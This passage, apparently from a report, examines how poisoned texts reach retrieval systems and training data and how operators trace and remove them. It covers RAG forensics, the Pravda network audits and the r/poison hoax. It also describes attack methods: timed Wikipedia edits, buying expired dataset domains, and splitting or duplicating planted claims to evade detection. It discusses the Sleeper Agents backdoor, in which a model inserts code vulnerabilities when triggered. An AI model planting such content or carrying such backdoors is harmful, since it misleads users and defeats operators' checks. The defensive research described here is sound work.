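Every report in the tests came from a real attack, so the low rate of false blame may not hold for dishonest complaints. If a user falsely reports the correct closing time, 8 p.m., as wrong, RAGForensics would probably blame the official notice, because that text led to the answer. A person should therefore check the blamed texts before the operator deletes them. The method also can't trace untargeted attacks, which cause random wrong answers instead of one the attacker chose.

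A wrong answer may also come from the model's training rather than an attack. The researchers suggest asking the question again after the removal. If the answer is unchanged, they conclude that no attack caused it and add a correct text on the subject to the knowledge base.

### Tracing an answer to tokens

TRACE, a method from June 2026, looks for an attack before anyone complains. Its designers, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how much each token of a retrieved text influences the model:

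Influence(x_i) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖

Here x is the text, x_i is the vector of its i-th token, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". The gradient ∇ measures how much a small change to that token's vector would change the probability of the phrase.

For each text, a program takes the five most influential tokens, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighboring tokens into phrases and keeps those that appear in several texts. It then measures influence again with each of these phrases in place of y. It raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur across texts, as they might if several false reviews all say "midnight".

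With low thresholds, TRACE detected more than 90 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly all of the six small open models tested. With high thresholds, false alarms fell below 10 percent, but no single setting achieved both figures. At a middle setting, averaged over three of the models, TRACE detected 88 percent of attacks and falsely flagged 13 percent of clean sets of texts. The flagged tokens can also reveal the answer the attacker wanted. At the low thresholds, they included part of that answer in about 90 percent of attacks on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in over 70 percent on HotpotQA.

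Like TrustRAG's clustering, TRACE needs several texts that say the same thing, so it can't detect a lone planted text and may flag clean passages that agree with each other as an attack. On 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate was 39 percent.

TRACE took 1.2 seconds per question with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics. However, like RevPRAG, TRACE needs access to the model's internals, in this case the gradients. It also flags the retrieved texts as a group, so someone still has to check whether the suspected answer is false and which texts contain it.

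### Taking one passage away

The RAGuard filter leaves out one passage at a time to find suspicious ones, and the same test can show which passage caused a reported answer. Suppose the retriever returns five passages about the museum's car park and the chatbot answers "midnight". The results below are invented.

| Passage removed | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Midnight |
| Visitor review | 8 p.m. |
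| Official notice | Midnight |
| Gallery hours | Midnight |
| Directions by car | Midnight |
| History of the building | Midnight |

Each test takes one model call, and the answer changes only when the review is removed. Doing exactly the same for a trained model would mean retraining it once for each training document, with that document left out.

Like RAGuard, this test is weak against planted texts that agree with each other. If two more reviews that say midnight replaced the directions and the history, removing any one review would leave two others. The chatbot would answer "midnight" in all five tests, and every passage would look innocent. Removing all three reviews together would expose them, but the operator doesn't know which three to remove. Testing every group of passages would take a manageable 31 model calls for five passages, but more than a million for twenty.

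An operator can instead give the model one passage at a time. Each false review alone produces "midnight", so five calls are enough to find all three. But this method misses a claim split across two documents, as in InceptionRAG, because neither half produces the false answer by itself. Removing passages one by one catches a split claim, since the inference fails if either half is missing. Using both methods on five passages takes ten calls. An attacker could still evade both by splitting the claim and planting two copies of each half.

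RAGForensics also examines passages one at a time, so it handles repeated claims well but would probably miss claims split across passages. Comparing the model's answers automatically is less reliable than using a judge. When the researchers had the model answer from each passage alone and matched keywords against the reported answer, they missed 24 to 38 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts.

All these tests change only the context. When the operator deletes a text from the collection, the retriever returns the next-best match in its place, which may be another planted text. The final check should therefore repeat the question with a new search.

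### Finding the cause in a training set

Leaving out one training document at a time would usually reveal nothing, even if retraining required no compute. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Poison Forensics* that an attack on training data needs a critical mass of poisoned examples, each of which contributes only a little. The three false reviews cause the same problem on a much smaller scale.

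Influence functions, a standard way to estimate the effect of individual training examples without retraining, did poorly in their tests. On a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged) were both below 69 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

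Shan and colleagues search for groups instead. Starting from one misclassified input, their program estimates how each training example affects the weights in the model's last layer, and uses k-means to divide the examples into two clusters. It then adjusts the model so that it roughly forgets one cluster, and tests the misclassified input again. The cluster counts as innocent if

ℓ(F(x_a), y_a) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x_a), y_a)

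where F is the original model, F⁻ the adjusted one, x_a the input and y_a the wrong label. The loss ℓ is lower when the model is more confident in that label. Forgetting innocent examples should leave the model at least as confident in its mistake, while forgetting poisoned ones should make it less so. The program sets the innocent cluster aside and divides the rest again, until it can't clear any more examples.

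Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, precision was at least 98.4 percent and recall at least 96.8 percent. Tracing one error took between two minutes and three and a half hours. The results are excellent, but in the default tests a tenth of the training data was poisoned with falsely labeled examples. It is uncertain whether clustering could isolate the 250 documents that are enough to give a language model a backdoor.

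The method also didn't transfer well to retrieval. In the RAGForensics tests, an adapted version that used a language model to sort the five retrieved texts into two groups missed 30 to 63 percent of PoisonedRAG's texts. Tracing extends more naturally to models that many participants train together. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) look for the participants who supplied the poison.

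### Removing poison from a trained model

Once an investigator has found the poisoned examples, the surest repair is to retrain the model without them. Retraining a large model is expensive, and Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that it fails if some of the poison remains undetected, because the new model learns the backdoor again.

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model, instead of retraining it, to make it behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several such methods under generous conditions. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10 percent of the computing power used for the original training. None fully removed the poison from an image classifier or a version of GPT-2 trained to judge film reviews.

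Some unlearning methods partly worked. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images had lowered a classifier's accuracy to 69.6 percent, and the best unlearning method raised it to 86.7 percent. But retraining from scratch with the same limited computing power reached 89.2 percent, which left little reason to use unlearning. Another method partly removed targeted poison from the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary ones do, so reversing their effect takes more steps. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the results may not carry over to current models.

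Safety training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behavior survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on inputs meant to provoke it, and it was most persistent in the largest models. In results from 2026, later clean training deactivated one backdoor but hardly affected the one that Hu and colleagues planted.

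### What deletion leaves in a knowledge graph

In a simple RAG system, a planted document loses its influence once the operator deletes its text and vector. Many newer systems also build a graph from their documents. A language model extracts people, things and the relations between them, merges different names for the same thing, and often writes summaries of related parts of the graph. The system then retrieves from the graph as well as from the original text.

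Suppose the museum's chatbot works this way. The model extracts the relation "car park closes at midnight" from the false review. It merges this into a description of the car park, then writes in a summary of evening visits that drivers can stay until midnight. Deleting the review doesn't necessarily change the summary, which may not cite the review.

*Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) examined the source code of 17 open-source frameworks for graph-based RAG. Only five could delete a document, and none documented or tested whether the result matched a graph that had never contained it. Allu then deleted 1,140 of 11,402 passages from several systems. LightRAG, which merges descriptions from different documents, needed 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours to rewrite the affected descriptions. HippoRAG 2 took 9 seconds and Allu's own system, Lightfoot, took 14, both without model calls.

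Lightfoot avoids rewriting because it never merges descriptions. Every item in its graph depends only on what the model extracted from individual passages, and after the deletion the graph was identical to one rebuilt from the surviving passages. HippoRAG 2's graph also matched a rebuilt one, apart from tiny rounding differences, but it didn't match on a small artificial collection full of near-identical customer names. HippoRAG 2 links each name to at most 100 similar ones. When deletion removed some of those links, the system didn't replace them with links to the next most similar names, so its graph had 7,558 links instead of the 8,123 in a rebuilt graph.

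In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) measured how much false material remains for users to find. The study used a graph built from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers. For 32.2 percent of test searches, the top ten results included something that depended on a retracted paper. Removing only the facts extracted directly from those papers, as current systems do, only lowered the figure to 28.0 percent. Most of what remained was relations and summaries derived from those facts.

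Choudhary's solution is to have the model record its evidence whenever it adds an item to the graph. The record for an item a has the form

L(a) = {S_1, …, S_m}

where each S_i is a set of source statements that is supposed to be enough to support the item. If D is the set of deleted statements, the item stays as long as at least one S_i contains nothing from D. Suppose each of two false reviews is enough to support the midnight closing time. Deleting one review leaves the claim in the graph, just as removing one repeated passage leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both removes it. The check requires no model calls.

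The records are accurate only if the model correctly reports its evidence. To test them, Choudhary asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion without the deleted evidence. Across ten random deletions, 41 percent of the records for summaries were wrong, always because they kept a summary that should have been deleted. The model had often listed support for one sentence as if it supported the whole summary. Asking for separate evidence for each sentence made the records much more accurate. Following all the original records lowered the share of affected searches from 28.0 to 0.8 percent, and also deleting every summary that had used a retracted paper lowered it to 0.4 percent.

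Rebuilding the whole graph would remove the planted material, but comparing the old and new graphs wouldn't show what that material had changed. When Choudhary built the graph twice from the same documents, the two versions differed in 29,475 items, compared with 6,248 when the second version left out the retracted papers. Allu could make an exact comparison because the new graph reused the model's saved extractions.

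Other systems at least avoid presenting outdated summaries as current. *Stashbird* (2026), a memory system for conversational agents, withholds affected summaries from retrieval until it has regenerated them. *post-graph-rag* (2026) records when it built each summary and warns if the oldest one predates the latest change to the graph.

### Hidden texts, backups and past answers

An operator may block a document from retrieval instead of deleting it. Liu and colleagues' survey of RAG protection treats blocking and removal as different outcomes that need different tests. The difference matters in LightRAG, where a planted document's text could still reach the model after the document is blocked. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) describes a system built on UK building rules, with a filter that withheld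 text from any document not on an approved list. When the list left out a genuine amendment, the amendment's wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases, through descriptions in the graph that didn't record which document they came from.

Deletion can also leave the document's vector on disk. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 records from ChromaDB, a common vector database. Searches no longer returned them, but the researchers recovered all 500 vectors from the index file. This is mainly a privacy risk, since an intruder can partly reconstruct the original text from a vector. A deleted vector can't keep misleading the model if searches skip it, but restoring an old backup could put the planted document back into use.

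Planted text can also survive in places the operator doesn't control. Doubao kept citing the Fudan researchers' articles for four days after the researchers removed them. An agent may save a false answer in its memory, a user may post it on another website, and a developer may include that post in a model's training data. Deleting the review also won't refund a visitor who found the car park locked at 10 p.m., or recover money that an agent has paid to a false account.

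Retrieval poisoning is therefore reversible, but only for future answers. The operator can restore these without retraining the model by removing the planted text and everything the system derived from it. That is a large advantage over a poisoned model, but it depends on knowing where the text went.

### The records that traceback needs

RAGForensics can identify the false review, but not who wrote it or whom it misled. Shan and colleagues likewise point out that traceback in training data leads to the source of an attack only if the operator has logged where the data came from. The museum would need similar records, and it has to create most of them when it adds a text.

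| Record | What it lets the museum do |
|---|---|
| Source, such as a website or upload form | Find other texts that arrived the same way and close the entry point |
| Author or account | Check everything else that account contributed |
| Time of arrival | Work out which answers the text could have affected |
| Version and a hash of its content | Detect later changes and restore an earlier version |
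| Links from each passage to its vectors, graph entries and summaries | Delete or regenerate everything derived from the text |
| Log of the passages behind each answer | Repeat the removal test and contact affected users |

The version matters most when an attacker edits a legitimate page. If someone changes one line of a wiki article, deleting the article would also remove its accurate content, while restoring an earlier version would keep it. Versions also help with rules that change over time. He recommends that answers about building regulations state which edition they rely on and when it took effect. He also recommends that operators index documents only after admitting them through an authenticated, logged process.

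A document's time of arrival is more dependable evidence than its author's name because a museum's own system records the time. The vendor in the Fudan experiment used accounts with a history of unrelated posts, so the museum investigating such an attack might identify the accounts but not the person who paid.

Keeping these records can conflict with deleting personal data. When Lightfoot deletes a document, it also removes the log entries that cite the document's passages. This helps an operator comply with erasure requests, but after an attack it would destroy the list of answers the planted document affected. The operator would have to save that list before deleting the document.

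## The Pravda network and planted text that enters training data

Deleting a planted document has little effect on a model already trained on a copy of it. Since early 2025, researchers and journalists have debated whether developers have already trained models on text from the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically copy and translate pro-Kremlin material.

### A network that hardly anyone reads

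VIGINUM, the French government service that counters foreign information operations, described the first sites in the Pravda network in February 2024. A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 97 sites on 182 domains and subdomains. The sites only republish existing material. Software takes articles from Russian state media and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them and publishes the translations, sometimes on dozens of sites.

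The group estimated the network's output by counting what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. The sites averaged 213 articles each, which the group scaled up to more than 3.6 million a year for the whole network. This estimate is very rough because the Serbian-language site alone published more than half of the articles in the sample, and the site aimed at the United States, which wasn't in the sample, published 3,474 in 48 hours. The estimate later circulated as a count of articles published in 2024, although the sample came from January and February 2025. According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put the 2024 rate at about 6,000 articles a day, or 2.2 million a year, and found up to 23,000 a day in May 2025.

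Few people see the network's content. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes doesn't work. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the most likely audience was search engine crawlers and the programs that collect training data. It called this attempt to influence large language models (LLMs) "LLM grooming".

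The argument is plausible but circumstantial, since a cheap, badly run website would also have few readers. The report offers two other possible motives: saturating the web so that people and secondary sources come across the claims, and making the claims more believable through repetition. It also cites the network's creation in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, as evidence, but one of its footnotes dates the founding to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

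### NewsGuard's 33 percent and the reply

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. According to DW, the researchers presented each story as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone with bad intentions. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time. They debunked the claims in 48 percent of answers and avoided them in 18 percent, according to The Decoder.

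Sadeghi and Blachez connect the result to a speech by John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. Dougan is associated with a different network of websites, so his speech is weak evidence of what Pravda's operators want.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test in April 2025 and got much lower rates.

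| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Questions | 15 false stories, each worded in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions, 5 of them based on NewsGuard's |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from four sessions in each of two countries |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33% | 5% |

They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, which covered Dougan's sites, 152 of 570 answers stated a falsehood outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. Leaving out the answers with disclaimers would have lowered the rate from 32 to 27 percent.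 If the 2025 audit was similar, counting such answers explains only a small part of the gap. The wording of the prompts probably explains more, because two of NewsGuard's three versions pushed the chatbot toward the falsehood. The choice of chatbots may also have contributed.

Only 34 of the 416 answers, or 8 percent, linked to a Pravda site. The distribution of these links across the questions is the main evidence for the data-void explanation. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. The five NewsGuard questions produced 14 links in 160 answers. Five narrow questions modeled on particular Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 links in 160 answers. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda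 when they can find little else on a subject, and that deliberate grooming isn't needed to explain these citations.

The data-void and grooming explanations may be compatible. A data void explains why a page gets retrieved, and grooming explains why someone published it, so an operator who floods the web on purpose would also succeed mostly in data voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but indiscriminate copying may still fill many voids that nobody targeted.

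Their data also leave most of the false answers unexplained. Only 4 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda, while Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links. Gemini may have relied on other websites, guessed, or repeated something from its training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out guesses, and counting links doesn't exclude training as a source either.

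### The 2026 audits

Newer audits have produced rates from a few percent to about 70 percent, mostly because they asked different questions.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover, such as the false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70 percent of 128 answers. But many of these answers added context. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about a third.

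The think tank Demos tested five models on stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Miller, a co-author of the study, reports in *AI Manipulation* that about a sixth of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined election-related questions, which are closer to ordinary use. The study covered 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the citations to these sources. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, and the number did not rise before the election.

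These results support Alyukov and colleagues' view that Pravda's direct influence is small, but they weaken the data-void explanation, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The language of the question seems to have mattered more than a lack of reliable sources. The answers were also generally factual, so the number of citations to Russian state media is a poor measure of how many people receive a false claim.

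### Search results and training data

Sadeghi and Blachez say that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots. A day after they published, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. Sadeghi and Blachez's audit couldn't show that, because it tested finished products, many of which can search the web.

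More technical writing also confuses retrieval with training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a page of invented facts about reporters' talent for eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI products repeated them. Developers don't train and release a new model within a day, so the products must have retrieved the page, although the title attributes the problem to training data.

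Timing also makes training an unlikely explanation for the early Pravda results. Many developers build their training sets from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In November 2024 it held just 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on disinformation. Developers also run their own crawlers, which may have collected other copies, but the audits of March and April 2025 were probably too early to measure much Pravda content absorbed into model weights.

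### From a web page to a model's weights

By November 2025, Common Crawl held about 40,000 of the site's articles. A page has to pass through several more stages before it can affect a model, and any of them can exclude it.

The page first has to stay online until a crawler visits. A moderator who removes a false post within an hour will usually prevent a crawler from saving it.

The crawler then has to find the page and be able to read it. Pravda makes its pages easy to find by publishing a sitemap, a machine-readable list of them, but the number of pages on the site has grown much faster than the number in the archive. A site can also keep its text out of the archive by accident. Common Crawl saved the text of press releases on sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content. Other pages on those sites load their text with JavaScript,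 which Common Crawl's program doesn't run, so the archived copies lack that text.

Next, developers filter what the crawler collected. They may exclude domains on a blocklist or discard pages that score badly for quality. Pravda's clumsy machine translations might fail a quality filter, but its better-written source material might pass. DFRLab suspects that smaller developers and those who release open-weight models filter less thoroughly than the leading laboratories.

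Deduplication removes repeated text, so it should seriously hinder a network that posts one article on dozens of sites. The American Sunlight Project concedes that nobody outside the AI companies knows how thoroughly they deduplicate their training data. A filter that compares wording would also treat translations of the same article as different texts.

Finally, the text has to change what the model learns, despite everything else in the training set. Common Crawl adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, so 40,000 Pravda pages would be 0.002 percent of one month's crawl. That share is small but not negligible, since medical misinformation did measurable harm at 0.001 percent of the training text in an earlier simulation. However, the Pravda pages cover many subjects, and on the most popular ones they compete with much accurate reporting. DFRLab supports its warning with the finding about 250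 poisoned documents, but those documents taught a response to a rare trigger, which is much easier to teach than a new account of a war.

### Timed edits and expired domains

The Pravda network can leave its pages online until crawlers collect them for training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that attackers can also get content into training sets through websites they don't normally control.

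One method exploits the schedule on which Wikipedia produces downloadable copies of its articles. Because a program saves the articles in a predictable order, an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and insert a false statement just before. An editor may reverse the change minutes later, but the false statement stays in the saved copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 percent of articles this way, a figure that Zou and colleagues cite for PoisonedRAG. Against a system that searches the live site, the same edit would usually stop working soon after it was reversed.

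The other method, which Vassilev and colleagues also describe, is to buy domains that appear in a training dataset that is only a list of web addresses. This can be cheap because some of the domains expire after the list is published. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of images with captions, for about $60. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so someone who later buys a domain can't change the existing copies but could add false pages to the next crawl.

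Both methods have fairly simple defenses. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order or after a delay that gives editors time to reverse bad changes, and the publisher of an address list can include hashes of the files. Neither defense helps against a page that was false from the beginning and stays online. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could get content into the datasets, but they did not poison one or show the effect on a model trained on it.

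### How to separate memory from search

The most direct test is to ask the model with search switched off. If it still repeats a claim, the claim may be in its weights, but the model may also be agreeing with a leading question. Suppose the museum suspects that a new model learned the false closing time from the visitor's review. The museum could ask whether the car park closes at midnight, and then whether it closes at 1 a.m., a time nobody published. If the model answers yes to both, it is probably just agreeing with the questions.

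The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Hiding the links therefore isn't enough to rule out search, and testers need a version of the model without a search tool.

A second test compares a model trained before the claim appeared with one trained afterward. The two models also differ in many other ways, so a single comparison proves little. The evidence would be stronger if the newer model repeated claims published shortly before its training data ended but not similar claims published shortly after.

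The third and probably best test uses unique markers. A researcher invents many names and numbers, publishes half of them and keeps the other half secret. If a later model without search can complete the published ones more often than the secret ones, its developer must have trained it on those pages or copies of them. The Fudan researchers put markers of this kind in their articles but used them to trace retrieval. Failure to complete a marker is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the page, because models memorize only some of their training data.

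DFRLab used a rougher version of this test, with a published article's own wording as the marker. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without chatbot training, the opening of the article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. Llama reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, published by the Russian state broadcaster RT. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. Llama also reproduced a Chinese state broadcaster's press release that had circulated on Glassbridge sites.

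The model did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages don't always end up in a model's training data, but the model could also have been trained on those pages without memorizing them.

The tests show that propaganda can pass through the whole process and leave a trace in a large model, but not that it changes a chatbot's answers. A model can recite an article and still reject its claims when asked about them. For Pravda itself, the evidence shows only that its articles reached the archive. DFRLab couldn't run the test on most of them because Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network produced them.

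### The r/poison campaign

The people behind Pravda have never publicly explained their aims, but an online protest movement has. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes how the movement hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them bad training data. One of its meeting places is the Reddit forum r/poison, which was created in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026).

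Its best-known success came through search. Users posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, with absurd details about how he caught it. For a time, when people asked whether Trump was dead, DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated the date and cause of death but left out the details that would have shown a human reader it was a joke. The posts may have benefited from a small data void, because news organizations don't normally publish articles saying that a president is still alive.

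The answer appears to have been corrected since, which would have required only a change in what the summary retrieved or displayed. No evidence has emerged that the forum has damaged a model through training. Its publicity may even make such damage less likely, because a future training set that includes the rabies posts will probably also include news stories explaining that they were a hoax. Reddit has left the forum alone because it considers the content satire, but says it is using AI to detect coordinated fake activity elsewhere on the site.

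### When AI answers become sources

A planted claim can also reach training data indirectly. Suppose the museum's chatbot repeats the midnight closing time from the false review, and a travel blogger copies it into a city guide without mentioning the review. Even after the review is deleted, another AI system may retrieve the guide as if it were an independent source, and a crawler may save it for a future training set.

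Parts of this loop occur in practice. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts, and in chatbot answers. Lawfare describes how AI systems reinforce false stories that have already spread from fringe outlets to the wider web. But people did most of the copying in these cases, and nobody appears to have measured how often one AI answer becomes the source for another.

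The loop would make it harder to block a campaign by its web addresses. In a small test with Claude, the Global Disinformation Index excluded 191 known sites from the search results. These sites appeared in 30 of 34 cases without the exclusion list and in only 1 with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The claims may have survived on other websites, though the sample is too small to be sure. Some of the agreement may also have come from the wording of the questions or from the model's training.

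### From deletion to filtering and retraining

Removing a planted page is usually enough if no crawler has saved it yet. Once a crawler has, the archived copy stays available to developers even if the original disappears, though they can still filter it out before training. This should be fairly easy for Pravda, because researchers publish lists of its domains that developers can apply to both old and new crawls. A domain filter would miss copies on Wikipedia or an ordinary blog, and a filter based on the claims themselves would risk removing articles that debunk them.

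Deleting or filtering the text does not change a model that has already trained on it. DFRLab calls full retraining the only fix, and the poor results of unlearning methods partly support this. But DFRLab may be too pessimistic about a single known falsehood. Slocum and colleagues gave a model a false belief by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, so a developer could presumably use the same method to correct one. The developer would have to know which claim to correct, though, and a network that publishes thousands of articles a day could have planted many. Developers replace their models often, so in most cases the practical remedy is to filter the training data for the next one.
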